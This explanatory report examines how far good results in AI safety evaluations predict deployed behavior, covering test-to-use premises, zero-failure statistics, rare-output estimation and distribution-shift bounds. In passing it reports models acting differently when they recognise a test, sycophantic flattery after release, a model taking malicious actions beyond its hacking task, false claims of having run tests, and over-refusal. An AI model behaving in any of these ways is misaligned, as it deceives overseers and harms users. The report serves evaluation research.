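# From Test Results to Real Use: When Good Behavior in AI Evaluations Predicts Behavior in Deployment

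## What is inferred when good test results are taken to mean safe use?

A behavioral evaluation tests a language model by running it on chosen inputs and grading what it does. Suppose a company gives its chat assistant 10,000 prompts, some ordinary and some asking for help that nobody should get, and a grader finds nothing harmful in any of the responses. The company releases the assistant, and soon millions of people are having ten million conversations a day with it. The company expects these conversations to go as well as the test did, but this is an inference, because the test included none of them.

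People routinely infer from good test results that a model is safe to use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before releasing a model, and that regulators have begun to treat them as their main evidence. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), people who deploy an agent (a model that acts through software tools) naturally assume from a good benchmark score that it is ready for real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), however, describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in pre-release tests and in real use.

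A program can grade a test by checking an outcome, such as whether a file still exists. A person can also read the response, or another language model can read it against a written rubric. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives a fairly typical example of the procedure. The testers sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and measured the share of responses that did not help with the harm. To see how often the model refused without cause, they also sent requests that sounded sensitive but were fine to answer. For longer exchanges, a second Claude model played a user who works gradually toward something harmful. Tests like these yield a misbehavior rate, which is the share of interactions in which a fixed grading procedure finds a given undesired behavior.

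A misbehavior rate measures a model's propensity, or what it tends to do, rather than its capability, or what it can do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that can assign staff to tasks for the best output but still lets gender or age influence who gets which job. They also point out that more capability only helps with a task, while too much or too little of a propensity can do harm. Too little caution can lead an assistant to help a poisoner, and too much can lead it to refuse to discuss chemistry homework, so Anthropic tests for both errors.

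Capabilities and propensities also carry over from tests to real use in different ways. A single success shows that a model can do something, but how often it tends to do it depends on the circumstances. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object to the usual practice of reporting one rate over a collection of prompts, because that rate changes with the mix of situations in the collection.

### The step from test to use

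A distribution over inputs assigns a probability to every input the model might receive. An input is everything in the model's context when it responds, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and whatever its tools have returned. D_eval is the distribution behind the test, and D_dep is the one behind real use. If the company picked its 10,000 prompts at random from a large pool, D_eval is the distribution of prompts in that pool. If its staff wrote the prompts, D_eval is partly a fiction, because we only treat the prompts as if they were drawn from a distribution.

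Independent sampling means that no draw affects any other, and test sets often don't meet this condition. If the company had written 400 prompts and paraphrased each into 25 versions, it would have 10,000 prompts but much less information than 10,000 independent prompts would provide. Under the standard correction that Kaur applies, even a mild correlation of 0.1 within groups of 25 reduces the effective number of prompts to about 2,900, or 29% of the total.

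Exchangeability is a weaker condition than being independent and identically distributed. A sequence is exchangeable if every reordering of it is equally probable, so an item's position gives no information about it. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, since an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely. The company needs to know whether its test prompts are exchangeable with the inputs that arrive later. If they are, someone who shuffled 10,000 test prompts together with 10,000 inputs from the first week of use could not separate them again better than chance, and the failure rate on the test prompts would be a fair forecast of the failure rate in that week.

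A loss ℓ(x, y) scores the response y to the input x, from 0 for harmless to 1 for the worst outcome on the scale. Risk is the expected value of the loss, meaning its average over all inputs, each weighted by its probability:

R_eval = E[ℓ(x, y)], where x comes from D_eval

R_dep = E[ℓ(x, y)], where x comes from D_dep

With yes-or-no grading the loss is always 0 or 1, and the risk is just the misbehavior rate.

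The company observes only an average over 10,000 prompts, here zero. It infers R_eval from that average by ordinary sampling theory, with an error that shrinks as the test grows. It then infers R_dep from R_eval, and a bigger test of the same kind doesn't help with this step. Kaur gives an extreme case in which the model fails on only one kind of input, which almost never appears in the test but almost always appears in use. R_eval is then close to 0 and R_dep is close to 1. Without a further assumption linking the two distributions, a clean test puts no upper limit on the risk in use.

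On paper the two formulas differ only in where x comes from. In practice the y in the second may come from a differently configured system, or from a model that has noticed it is no longer in a test. The grader's ℓ may not be the ℓ that anyone cares about. And D_dep moves. The step from R_eval to R_dep therefore rests on five premises:

1. The test inputs represent real use.
2. The system in the test (weights, instructions, tools) is the system in use.
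3. The model does not react to being tested.
4. The grader catches the misbehavior.
5. Usage stays stable after release.

### How each premise can fail alone

Suppose the company's test prompts were all single questions, but its users hold forty-turn conversations in which the assistant gradually becomes less cautious. Even if the test were otherwise faultless, the forecast would be wrong because the inputs were unrepresentative. A test can also overstate how often a model fails in use. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main safety benchmarks consist of cases that earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Statisticians can correct a known mismatch by importance weighting, which counts each test result in proportion to how much more common its input is in use than in the test, but only where the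 two distributions overlap.

Even when the test prompts are sound, results may not carry over if a company tests the bare model and its product team then adds instructions. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests when it ran without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before the conversation), and to 99.53% on the consumer site claude.ai, which supplies one. The weights were identical, but the failure rate was about eleven times higher without the system prompt. The effect of instructions also varies between models, so a developer can't measure it once and reuse the figure. In OpenAI's tests of office work, a policy telling the model when to ask for approval cut unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

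A model may also behave better because it recognizes from the prompt that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, such awareness appeared to shape some concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2. This could count as a case of unrepresentative inputs, since whatever reveals the test must be somewhere in the input, but it deserves separate mention because testers can match real use in topic, language and length and still leave that cue in.

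Graders miss anything outside what they read. If the assistant reports that it ran a customer's software tests and they all passed, a grader that sees only this message will mark it as helpful, whether or not the assistant ran anything. Graders also reward the wrong things. OpenAI found that its health benchmarks can favor longer answers, which have more chances to satisfy the rubric, and now adjusts the scores for length. The adjustment took 5.4 points off the older model GPT-5.5's score of 57.2. Anthropic's grader errs on the strict side by design, and it flagged responses for including procedural detail even though they discouraged drug use.

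Finally, the company might get all of this right for January and be wrong by June, because use can change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after a failed update to ChatGPT that spring, says that people had started to use the chatbot for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had not seen as much even a year earlier. Release itself can cause such changes, as users discover what an assistant is good for and attackers discover what gets past it.

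### External and construct validity

Research on AI evaluation now commonly uses terms that social scientists developed long before chatbots existed. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) defines external validity as the extent to which a finding holds for other people, settings and times. Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure, for example whether a "harmless response rate" tracks harmlessness. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces the two ideas to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl in 1955 and to a 2002 textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell.

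External validity depends on representative inputs, an unchanged system and stable usage, while construct validity depends on whether the grader catches the misbehavior. A model's reaction to testing affects both, because a test the model recognizes measures how it behaves when observed rather than how it behaves in general. High accuracy on held-out data establishes neither kind of validity. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that when researchers randomly split one dataset into training and test halves, a quirk of the data can survive in both, and a model that has learned the quirk will pass.

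OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, shows that a model can do well on tests and still behave badly in use. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. Before release, OpenAI had run its usual tests of behavior, which generally looked good, and had given the new version to a small number of real users, who seemed to like it. The second test had strong external validity because it involved real users and the actual candidate model. But it measured whether people liked the responses, and people can like flattery. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the test results were good. It began to withdraw the update on April 28, three days after the rollout finished, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week,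 according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### Three claims that a clean test may have to support

Even if all five premises hold and the prompts are independent, how strongly the company's failure-free test results support its claim depends on what it wants to claim.

Good test results most easily support a claim about the average failure rate. If a model has zero failures in 10,000 independent trials, the upper limit on its failure rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3 in 10,000. This calculation is the "rule of three" from medical statistics, and Kaur recommends that laboratories report its result instead of a bare zero. The limit is informative, but at ten million conversations a day it still allows about 3,000 harmful ones.

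Another claim is that the new assistant is safer than the old one. This claim needs somewhat weaker premises. If both models face the same prompts and the same grader, errors that affect them equally tend to cancel, so OpenAI can compare its models on unusually hard prompts without presenting the absolute failure rates as estimates for real use. But the comparison needs a larger sample. By Kaur's figures, 299 prompts without a failure are enough to make a 1% failure rate implausible, but an 80% chance of telling a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate takes about 3,700 prompts per model. And if the old assistant also had zero failures in 10,000 prompts, the company can't claim an improvement.

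Which model ranks higher can also depend on the setup. In Anthropic's results, Claude Fable 5.1 did worse than Claude Opus 5 without a system prompt (94.67% against 96.34%) but better on claude.ai (99.53% against 98.54%). A customer choosing the safer of the two would need to know which setup resembles their own. Comparisons that combine scores from separate reports are even less reliable. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. Where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases.

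The hardest claim to support is that the assistant will never do some rare and terrible thing. By Kaur's calculation, a model that does it once in 10,000 conversations would still get through the company's test without a failure 36.8% of the time, and a model that does it once in 100,000 would do so 90.5% of the time. The second model would fail about a hundred times a day in use. To keep the chance of missing its failures below 5%, the company would need to test roughly 300,000 prompts and see no failures. No number of clean prompts can rule the behavior out, although one reproduced failure is enough to show that the assistant is capable of it.

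Average risk is poor evidence for this claim, because a catastrophe with the maximum loss of 1 that happens once in a million conversations adds only 0.000001 to R_dep. A developer who wants to rule out such a catastrophe needs other evidence, usually presented in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

The premise about representative inputs also matters more here, since a rare failure may occur only in a situation that the testers never thought to include. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra worked on very hard hacking challenges with a forbidden shortcut planted nearby, and never attacked the shortcut. OpenAI cautions that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real settings. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then tested the same model on simulated hacking challenges in which internet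 access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. The institute could not yet say how much Astra's suspicion that the setting was simulated had affected its behavior.

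## How much can testing show when the test inputs do come from real use?

Suppose the company draws 100,000 test conversations independently and at random from exactly the distribution its users will produce, and grades every response correctly. D_eval and D_dep are then the same, so R_eval equals R_dep. If the assistant never misbehaves in the test, the company has shown that the misbehavior rate is probably low, but not that it is zero.

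### The zero-failure bound

If the assistant misbehaves at rate p, it gets through one random conversation cleanly with probability 1 − p, and through n independent ones with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean test would have been only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the limit is very close to 3/n, which is the rule of three. After 100,000 conversations without a failure, the limit is about 3 in 100,000, or 300 failures a day at ten million conversations a day.

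| Clean test conversations | 95% upper limit on the rate | Failures a day this allows | Time users take to have as many conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 1.4 minutes |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 300 | 14 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 30 | 2.4 hours |
| 30,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 | 3 days |

The last row follows a general pattern. To claim with 95% confidence that some amount of use will bring less than one failure on average, a developer needs a test about three times as large as that use, with no failures. A single failure in the test raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and a grader that catches only half of all failures doubles the limit.

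### The same problem in aircraft software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli applied this arithmetic to programs that control aircraft and nuclear reactors. They also assumed a constant probability p of failure per input. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about 10 billion hours between failures. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

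Engineers had hoped to shorten such tests by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the line continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs. But bug 23 would be so rare that testers would wait about 340,000 years for it to cause a failure.

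They did find an exception. If a system receives only one input a day, and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.3 years instead of 1.14 million. A popular chat assistant is at the other extreme, because one set of weights serves everybody. At ten million conversations a day, it would handle about 116 every second.

Perhaps other evidence could make up for the missing tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined this with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the test results. If the observer begins by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, then after a failure-free period t₀ the chance of surviving a further period t is

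t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a system with a clean record has an even chance of running as long again without a failure. After its 100,000 clean conversations, the company would have an even chance of seeing a failure in the next 100,000, which is about 14 minutes of use. It would have a 1% chance of getting through the first day without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that this starting point is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about what they have built. They therefore calculated how confident an observer would have to be before the test to reach the required confidence after it. Suppose the requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts a thousand hours. In one of their examples, a test with no failures raises the observer's estimate of that chance from 45.8% to 50%, so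 nearly all of the final confidence was there before the test.

A record of past success doesn't add much either. If a method has produced n successful products out of n, and the observer had no opinion about it beforehand, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer whose last five models all proved safe, that leaves a one-in-seven chance that the sixth is not. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that software engineers had no convincing measure of similarity.

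Testing can still support more modest claims. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines that did not let anyone assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible for a chat assistant.

### What carries over to language models

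The same arithmetic applies to AI models, but the costs are different. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive fault-tolerant system. A model developer can run thousands of copies at once, so 30 million test conversations are at least conceivable. Grading them is harder. If the true misbehavior rate is one in a million and the grader wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses, someone will have to sort through about a hundred false alarms for every real failure.

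It is less safe to assume that trials are independent for language models than it was for simple software. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the older definitions to language models, including an "operational profile" that gives the probability of each task in practice. It also repeats a traditional condition, that tasks are rare and the system's memory effectively resets between them. Separate chats more or less meet the memory requirement, but an agent that keeps notes from one task to the next does not, since one bad note can spoil many later tasks.

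The assumption of a constant p is also doubtful, because people change how they use an assistant and developers keep replacing the model. Butler and Finelli remark that a varying p only makes the problem harder. Littlewood and Strigini add that after a repair, another long test seems to be the only way to become confident that the repair introduced no new fault. This applies even more to retraining, which can change a model's response to any input. A clean record from before the retraining is then only evidence of past success with a similar product.

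One difference helps testers. In the older model, each input to a program in a given state either works or fails. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt might produce 9,999 refusals and then a recipe for poison. The zero-failure bound still holds, with each trial consisting of a random prompt and a random response. But testers can also run the same prompt many times and measure how close it comes to causing a failure. Littlewood and Strigini complained that software gives no such warning, because it fails on odd combinations of events rather than under a measurable stress that builds up beforehand.

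### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this extra information to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test. They call the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behavior its elicitation probability. Their method goes as follows:

1. Draw a few hundred queries and estimate the elicitation probability p of each one.
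2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each record the fraction S of test queries that score at least as high. For the top score among 1,000 queries, S is 1/1,000.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, through these ten points.
5. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). The result is a forecast for the most dangerous query in the deployment.

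The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima such as the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the scores follow the Gumbel type, for which log S is nearly linear in the far tail. They give some reasons to expect this, but their main evidence is that the line often fits.

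Suppose, as an invented example, that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Then −log p has dropped from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. If the line is straight, it drops by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast for the worst query is about 5% among 10,000 queries and 13% among 100,000. The company could see no failures in its test and still expect some user to send a prompt that elicits the behavior about 13% of the time.

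To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They split the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then used the test sets to forecast the behavior of four Claude models on the deployment sets. In most of these experiments, the behavior was producing one specific harmful sentence, whose probability they could compute without sampling responses.

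The straight-line method's forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. But its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed very badly. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. For deployments of 10,000 queries, the average error fell from 2.2 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they falsely reassure the developer. The straight-line method gave these 34% of the time, and the bell curve gave them 72% of the time.

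The worst query is not the only thing a developer might want to forecast. Jones and colleagues also predicted the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one bad response when each query gets one response:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The overall risk of bad behavior in deployment can be high even if the risk from each query is low, because small risks add up over many queries. Forecasts from 1,000 test queries to as many as 500,000 deployment queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

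A model can word the same instructions in many ways, so one specific sentence is a poor stand-in for harmful help in general. Jones and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku by sampling responses and looking for a key term from the instructions. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. But they drew at most 500 responses per query, so they could not measure probabilities much below 1 in 500, which left less room for large errors.

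They also tested a case without hostile users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown under 100,000 different system prompts, like those a developer might write for a sales or medical assistant. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no test prompt had made that answer the more likely one, which is when a developer would need a forecast. Multiple-choice answers may also differ from what a model does in open-ended work.

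The method has not been tested at the scale the company needs. The experiments covered at most three orders of magnitude between test and deployment, and going from 1,000 test queries to one day's ten million conversations takes four. Jones and colleagues expect the same line to continue, but lacked the resources to run the millions or billions of queries needed to check. A line fitted to the ten highest scores also cannot predict failures of a different kind. If the assistant misbehaves only when a conversation contains a certain rare phrase, and none of the test queries contains it, those scores will not reflect the problem.

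The forecast also depends on this section's premise that test inputs come from real use. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution (D_eval = D_dep), and they study only the change in the number of queries. They acknowledge that real adversaries adjust their queries based on which ones get past the model.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

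Most of the responses in such a test are harmless and contribute little information. Importance sampling gets more out of each one. It uses the same reweighting that can correct a mismatched test set, except that here the tester creates the mismatch on purpose. Let P be the distribution of interest and Q another one under which failures are common. The tester samples x₁ to xₙ from Q and estimates the failure rate under P as

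(1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If some failure is 1,000 times as common under Q as under P, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. The method requires that Q can produce every failure that P can, and that the tester can calculate P(x).

When the prompt is fixed, P(x) is available because the model assigns a probability to every response. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed that checking one response per request can miss much of a model's harmful behavior. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak tricks. Llama-3.1-8B's most predictable response gave harmful help on 1.6% of the requests. When the model generated 10,000 random responses per request, at least one gave harmful help on 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from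 0.3% to 17.9%.

They then built an unsafe version of each model to serve as Q, by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that makes it less likely to refuse. Estimates from reweighted samples of the unsafe version matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the weights, so an outside tester of a closed model can't use it.

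Angell and colleagues also found that a prompt's risk depends heavily on its wording. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's probability of a harmful response was about one in a million. Another model wrote 25 innocent paraphrases, and for the worst of them the probability was 19%. An accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to similar prompts, and a developer has to sample prompts too. Angell and colleagues estimated the risk of 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and used the results to predict the worst case among the rest. The predictions were good, but the test was easy. They split the set at random, so paraphrases of the same request would have been in both groups, and the unseen prompts were about as similar to the tested ones as they could be.

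Sampling over prompts raises the question of how likely a user is to type any given prompt. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) gave the name "low probability estimation" to the problem of estimating how likely a model is to produce a rare output when its inputs come from a formally specified distribution. In small models, importance sampling over inputs did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both did better than plain random sampling.

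Such methods can be inaccurate for very rare outputs. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested them on transformers of one to four layers, for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They knew the true values from earlier runs on about four billion random inputs. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no input that produced the output and returned an estimate of zero, which is as misleading as a test that finds no failures. The older activation-based method tended to estimate too high. Parulekar and Liu proposed a method that was less biased, but its accuracy varied more from one output to another. They suggest that an auditor worried about catastrophes may reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

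The method uses splitting, which breaks one very small probability into a product of larger ones. The tester finds the most extreme tenth of a sample, generates new cases at least that extreme, finds the most extreme tenth of those, and so on. Six steps reach an event with a probability of one in a million, although no step involves anything rarer than one in ten.

Splitting also works on closed models if the tester applies it to prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used it to estimate how often a prompt makes a model produce 20,000 or more tokens (words or pieces of words). With 3,700 prompts, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting was about 3 in 10,000. Plain sampling of that many prompts would have found only about one case. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%.

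When failures cluster, importance sampling over inputs can also greatly reduce the number of model runs needed. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated variants of school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers in a template. In one template, 82% of the failures of a small OpenAI model involved the fraction 2/7. By repeatedly shifting the sampling toward values that had caused errors, they cut the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. They found that failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4 among models that were all more than 99.9% accurate. But they had to leave out the pairs of model and template for which they saw too few failures, and the failure rates they measured were around 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, well above the 1 in 100,000 implied by the title.

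All of these estimates hold for the distribution the tester chose, and they apply to real use only if real inputs follow the same distribution. Kim and colleagues could calculate P(x) because they made every variant equally likely. Eshra and colleagues built their prompts from random strings of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a small auxiliary model. Some estimates changed by up to a hundredfold when they switched to a different auxiliary model, and they warn that their figures do not measure how common the behavior is in deployment. A developer can get more realistic prompts by replaying past conversations, but can then only sample from the distribution and cannot calculate the probability of each conversation. As Eshra and colleagues note, such direct sampling again loses resolution when the behavior is rare.

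## Why do covariate-shift and domain-adaptation bounds say so little about language models?

A company's test prompts almost never have exactly the same distribution as its users' prompts. Machine-learning researchers have long studied this mismatch in classifiers, such as when someone trains a spam filter on office email and uses it on personal email, or when a hospital buys a scanner whose images differ from the ones its diagnostic software was trained on. The resulting theory offers two ways to estimate or bound R_dep from R_eval when D_eval and D_dep differ. One is to reweight the test results, and the other is to add a penalty for the distance between the distributions. Both are mathematically sound, but for language models they usually give weak guarantees or none.

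### Reweighting the test results

Let p_eval(x) and p_dep(x) be the probabilities of input x in the test and in use, and let L(x) be the average loss over the model's possible responses to x. Then

R_dep = Σ p_dep(x) · L(x) = Σ p_eval(x) · w(x) · L(x), where w(x) = p_dep(x) / p_eval(x)

The last sum is an average over test inputs, so a developer can estimate it with the importance-sampling formula, using D_dep as P and D_eval as Q. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analyzed this use of importance weighting in 2000.

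The formula assumes covariate shift, meaning that some inputs become more or less common but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) shows that, in general, the weight has to compare the probabilities of whole input-outcome pairs, which requires graded data from both settings. Under covariate shift, the probability of the outcome given the input is the same in both settings, so it cancels and only the input probabilities remain.

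Suppose half of the company's 10,000 test prompts are harmful requests, but only 1% of requests in real use are. The assistant fails on 50 of the 5,000 harmful prompts and 5 of the 5,000 ordinary ones, so its overall failure rate on the test is 0.55%. Each harmful prompt gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each ordinary one gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weighted failure rate is (50 × 0.02 + 5 × 1.98)/10,000, or about 0.11%.

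Reweighting can also reveal that a classifier that is accurate on its training distribution will fail in use. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy classifier whose training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while every input in use falls in a narrow band at the top of that range. If the band is 1% wide, the best threshold rule is 99% accurate on the training distribution but wrong on every input in use, because all its errors lie in the band. Importance weighting gives inputs in the band a weight of 100 and all others a weight of zero, and correctly estimates the error rate in use at 100%.

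This correction is expensive, because only about 100 of every 10,000 tests fall in the sliver and the rest count for nothing. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

With equal weights this is n, and in the sliver example it is 100. Kouw and Loog give a much worse case, in which inputs follow a bell curve with variance 1 in the source and a wider bell curve with the same center in the target. Once the target's variance exceeds 2, the variance of the weights is infinite. One sample then tends to get nearly all the weight, so the estimate depends almost entirely on that sample.

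Without overlap, some weights have a zero in the denominator and reweighting can't help. Where the distributions overlap, a developer with samples from both settings can estimate the weights without calculating the probability of any conversation, for example by training a classifier to tell the samples apart. If the samples are equally large and the classifier gives an input a probability e of being a test, the input's weight is (1 − e)/e. But the easier it is to tell tests from real use, the more extreme these weights become.

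### Adding a penalty for distance

Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a bound in 2010 that needs no weights. It concerns a classifier h that a learning algorithm picks from a class H of possible classifiers, using labeled data from a source distribution S. The goal is a low error R_T(h) on a target distribution T:

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

| Term | Meaning | Can a developer measure it before release? |
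|---|---|---|
| R_S(h) | Error rate on the source | Yes, by testing |
| d_HΔH(S, T) | Twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees on source inputs and on target inputs | Yes for simple classes, with ungraded inputs from both distributions |
| λ | The lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves | No, because it needs correct labels for target inputs |

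The divergence d_HΔH ignores any difference between the distributions that no pair of classifiers in H can pick up. This makes it smaller than other distances and easier to estimate, but the estimate adds an error term that depends on the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. In the version that Redko and colleagues give, with m inputs from each distribution and confidence 1 − δ, this term is

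4 √((2 · VC · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

The term soon becomes negligible for a class of simple threshold rules, but for a class with a VC dimension of one billion, each sample would need about 100 trillion inputs to bring it below 0.1. Collecting that many inputs would take more than 27,000 years at ten million conversations a day.

The bound needs the λ term because a small divergence can be misleading. In another example from the survey, inputs lie at evenly spaced points on a line. The source uses the odd-numbered points, where the right answer is always 0, and the target uses the even-numbered points, where it is always 1. The classifiers are threshold rules, which split the line once. Two such rules disagree on some interval, and any interval contains nearly equal shares of both sets of points, so the divergence is close to zero. Covariate shift also holds, since each point has one correct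 answer. Yet the rule that is perfect on the source is wrong on almost every target input. Only λ, which is close to 1 here, reflects the problem, and nobody can measure it without target labels.

All of this concerns learning. The bound covers every classifier in H at once because the algorithm might choose any of them, and λ describes whether a good choice exists. A company that is about to release an assistant has already made its choice. If H contains only that one model, no pair in H ever disagrees, the divergence is zero, and λ is R_S(h) + R_T(h). The bound then becomes

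R_T(h) ≤ 2 R_S(h) + R_T(h)

which is true of any model and useless. Redko and colleagues mention this degenerate case when they compare the bound with a later one.

A simpler argument works for a fixed model. The difference between the two risks is

R_dep − R_eval = Σ (p_dep(x) − p_eval(x)) · L(x)

Since L(x) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the model always fails on inputs that are likelier in use and never fails on the others. The sum then equals the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event. So

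R_dep ≤ R_eval + TV(D_eval, D_dep)

This inequality has no λ and no class H, but it gives a useful limit only when test inputs and real ones are almost indistinguishable. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on R_eval is about 3 in 10,000. To keep the limit on R_dep within 6 in 10,000, the distance must not exceed 0.0003. Given an even mix of test inputs and real ones, the best possible detector would then be right at most 50.015% of the time.

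A developer can't confirm that the distance is so small either. As Redko and colleagues note, no one can estimate total variation distance for arbitrary distributions from finite samples. A detector that can tell tests from use gives a lower limit on the distance, but a detector's failure doesn't show that the distance is small, because the detector may just be poor.

### Which assumption fails for a language model

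In older applications, people mostly worried that the relation between input and outcome would change. Kouw and Loog give the example of a system that predicts complications in flu patients, where the definition of a complication later changes. The same patient then has a different correct label, and no reweighting of patients can fix that. Overlap seemed less of a problem, because a cholesterol level that is common in one hospital will at least occasionally turn up in another.

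Covariate shift is usually the doubtful assumption, but it nearly holds for language models. Once training stops, the weights are frozen, and the model computes a probability for every possible response from the text in its context. If x includes everything in that context, the same x gives the same distribution of responses in a test as in use. This is true even of a model that behaves well only in tests, because it must be responding to something in x. Overlap is the assumption that fails, because the full context of a test often differs visibly from anything a user would produce.

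The company could describe its inputs more coarsely, for example by recording only the user's last message. A test prompt and a real message might then match word for word, which improves overlap. But the system prompt or earlier conversation could still differ, and then the same recorded input would lead to different behavior. Statisticians face the same trade-off when they compare treated with untreated patients. Recording more about each patient makes it more plausible that they have accounted for every relevant difference, but it also makes it harder to find treated and untreated patients who match.

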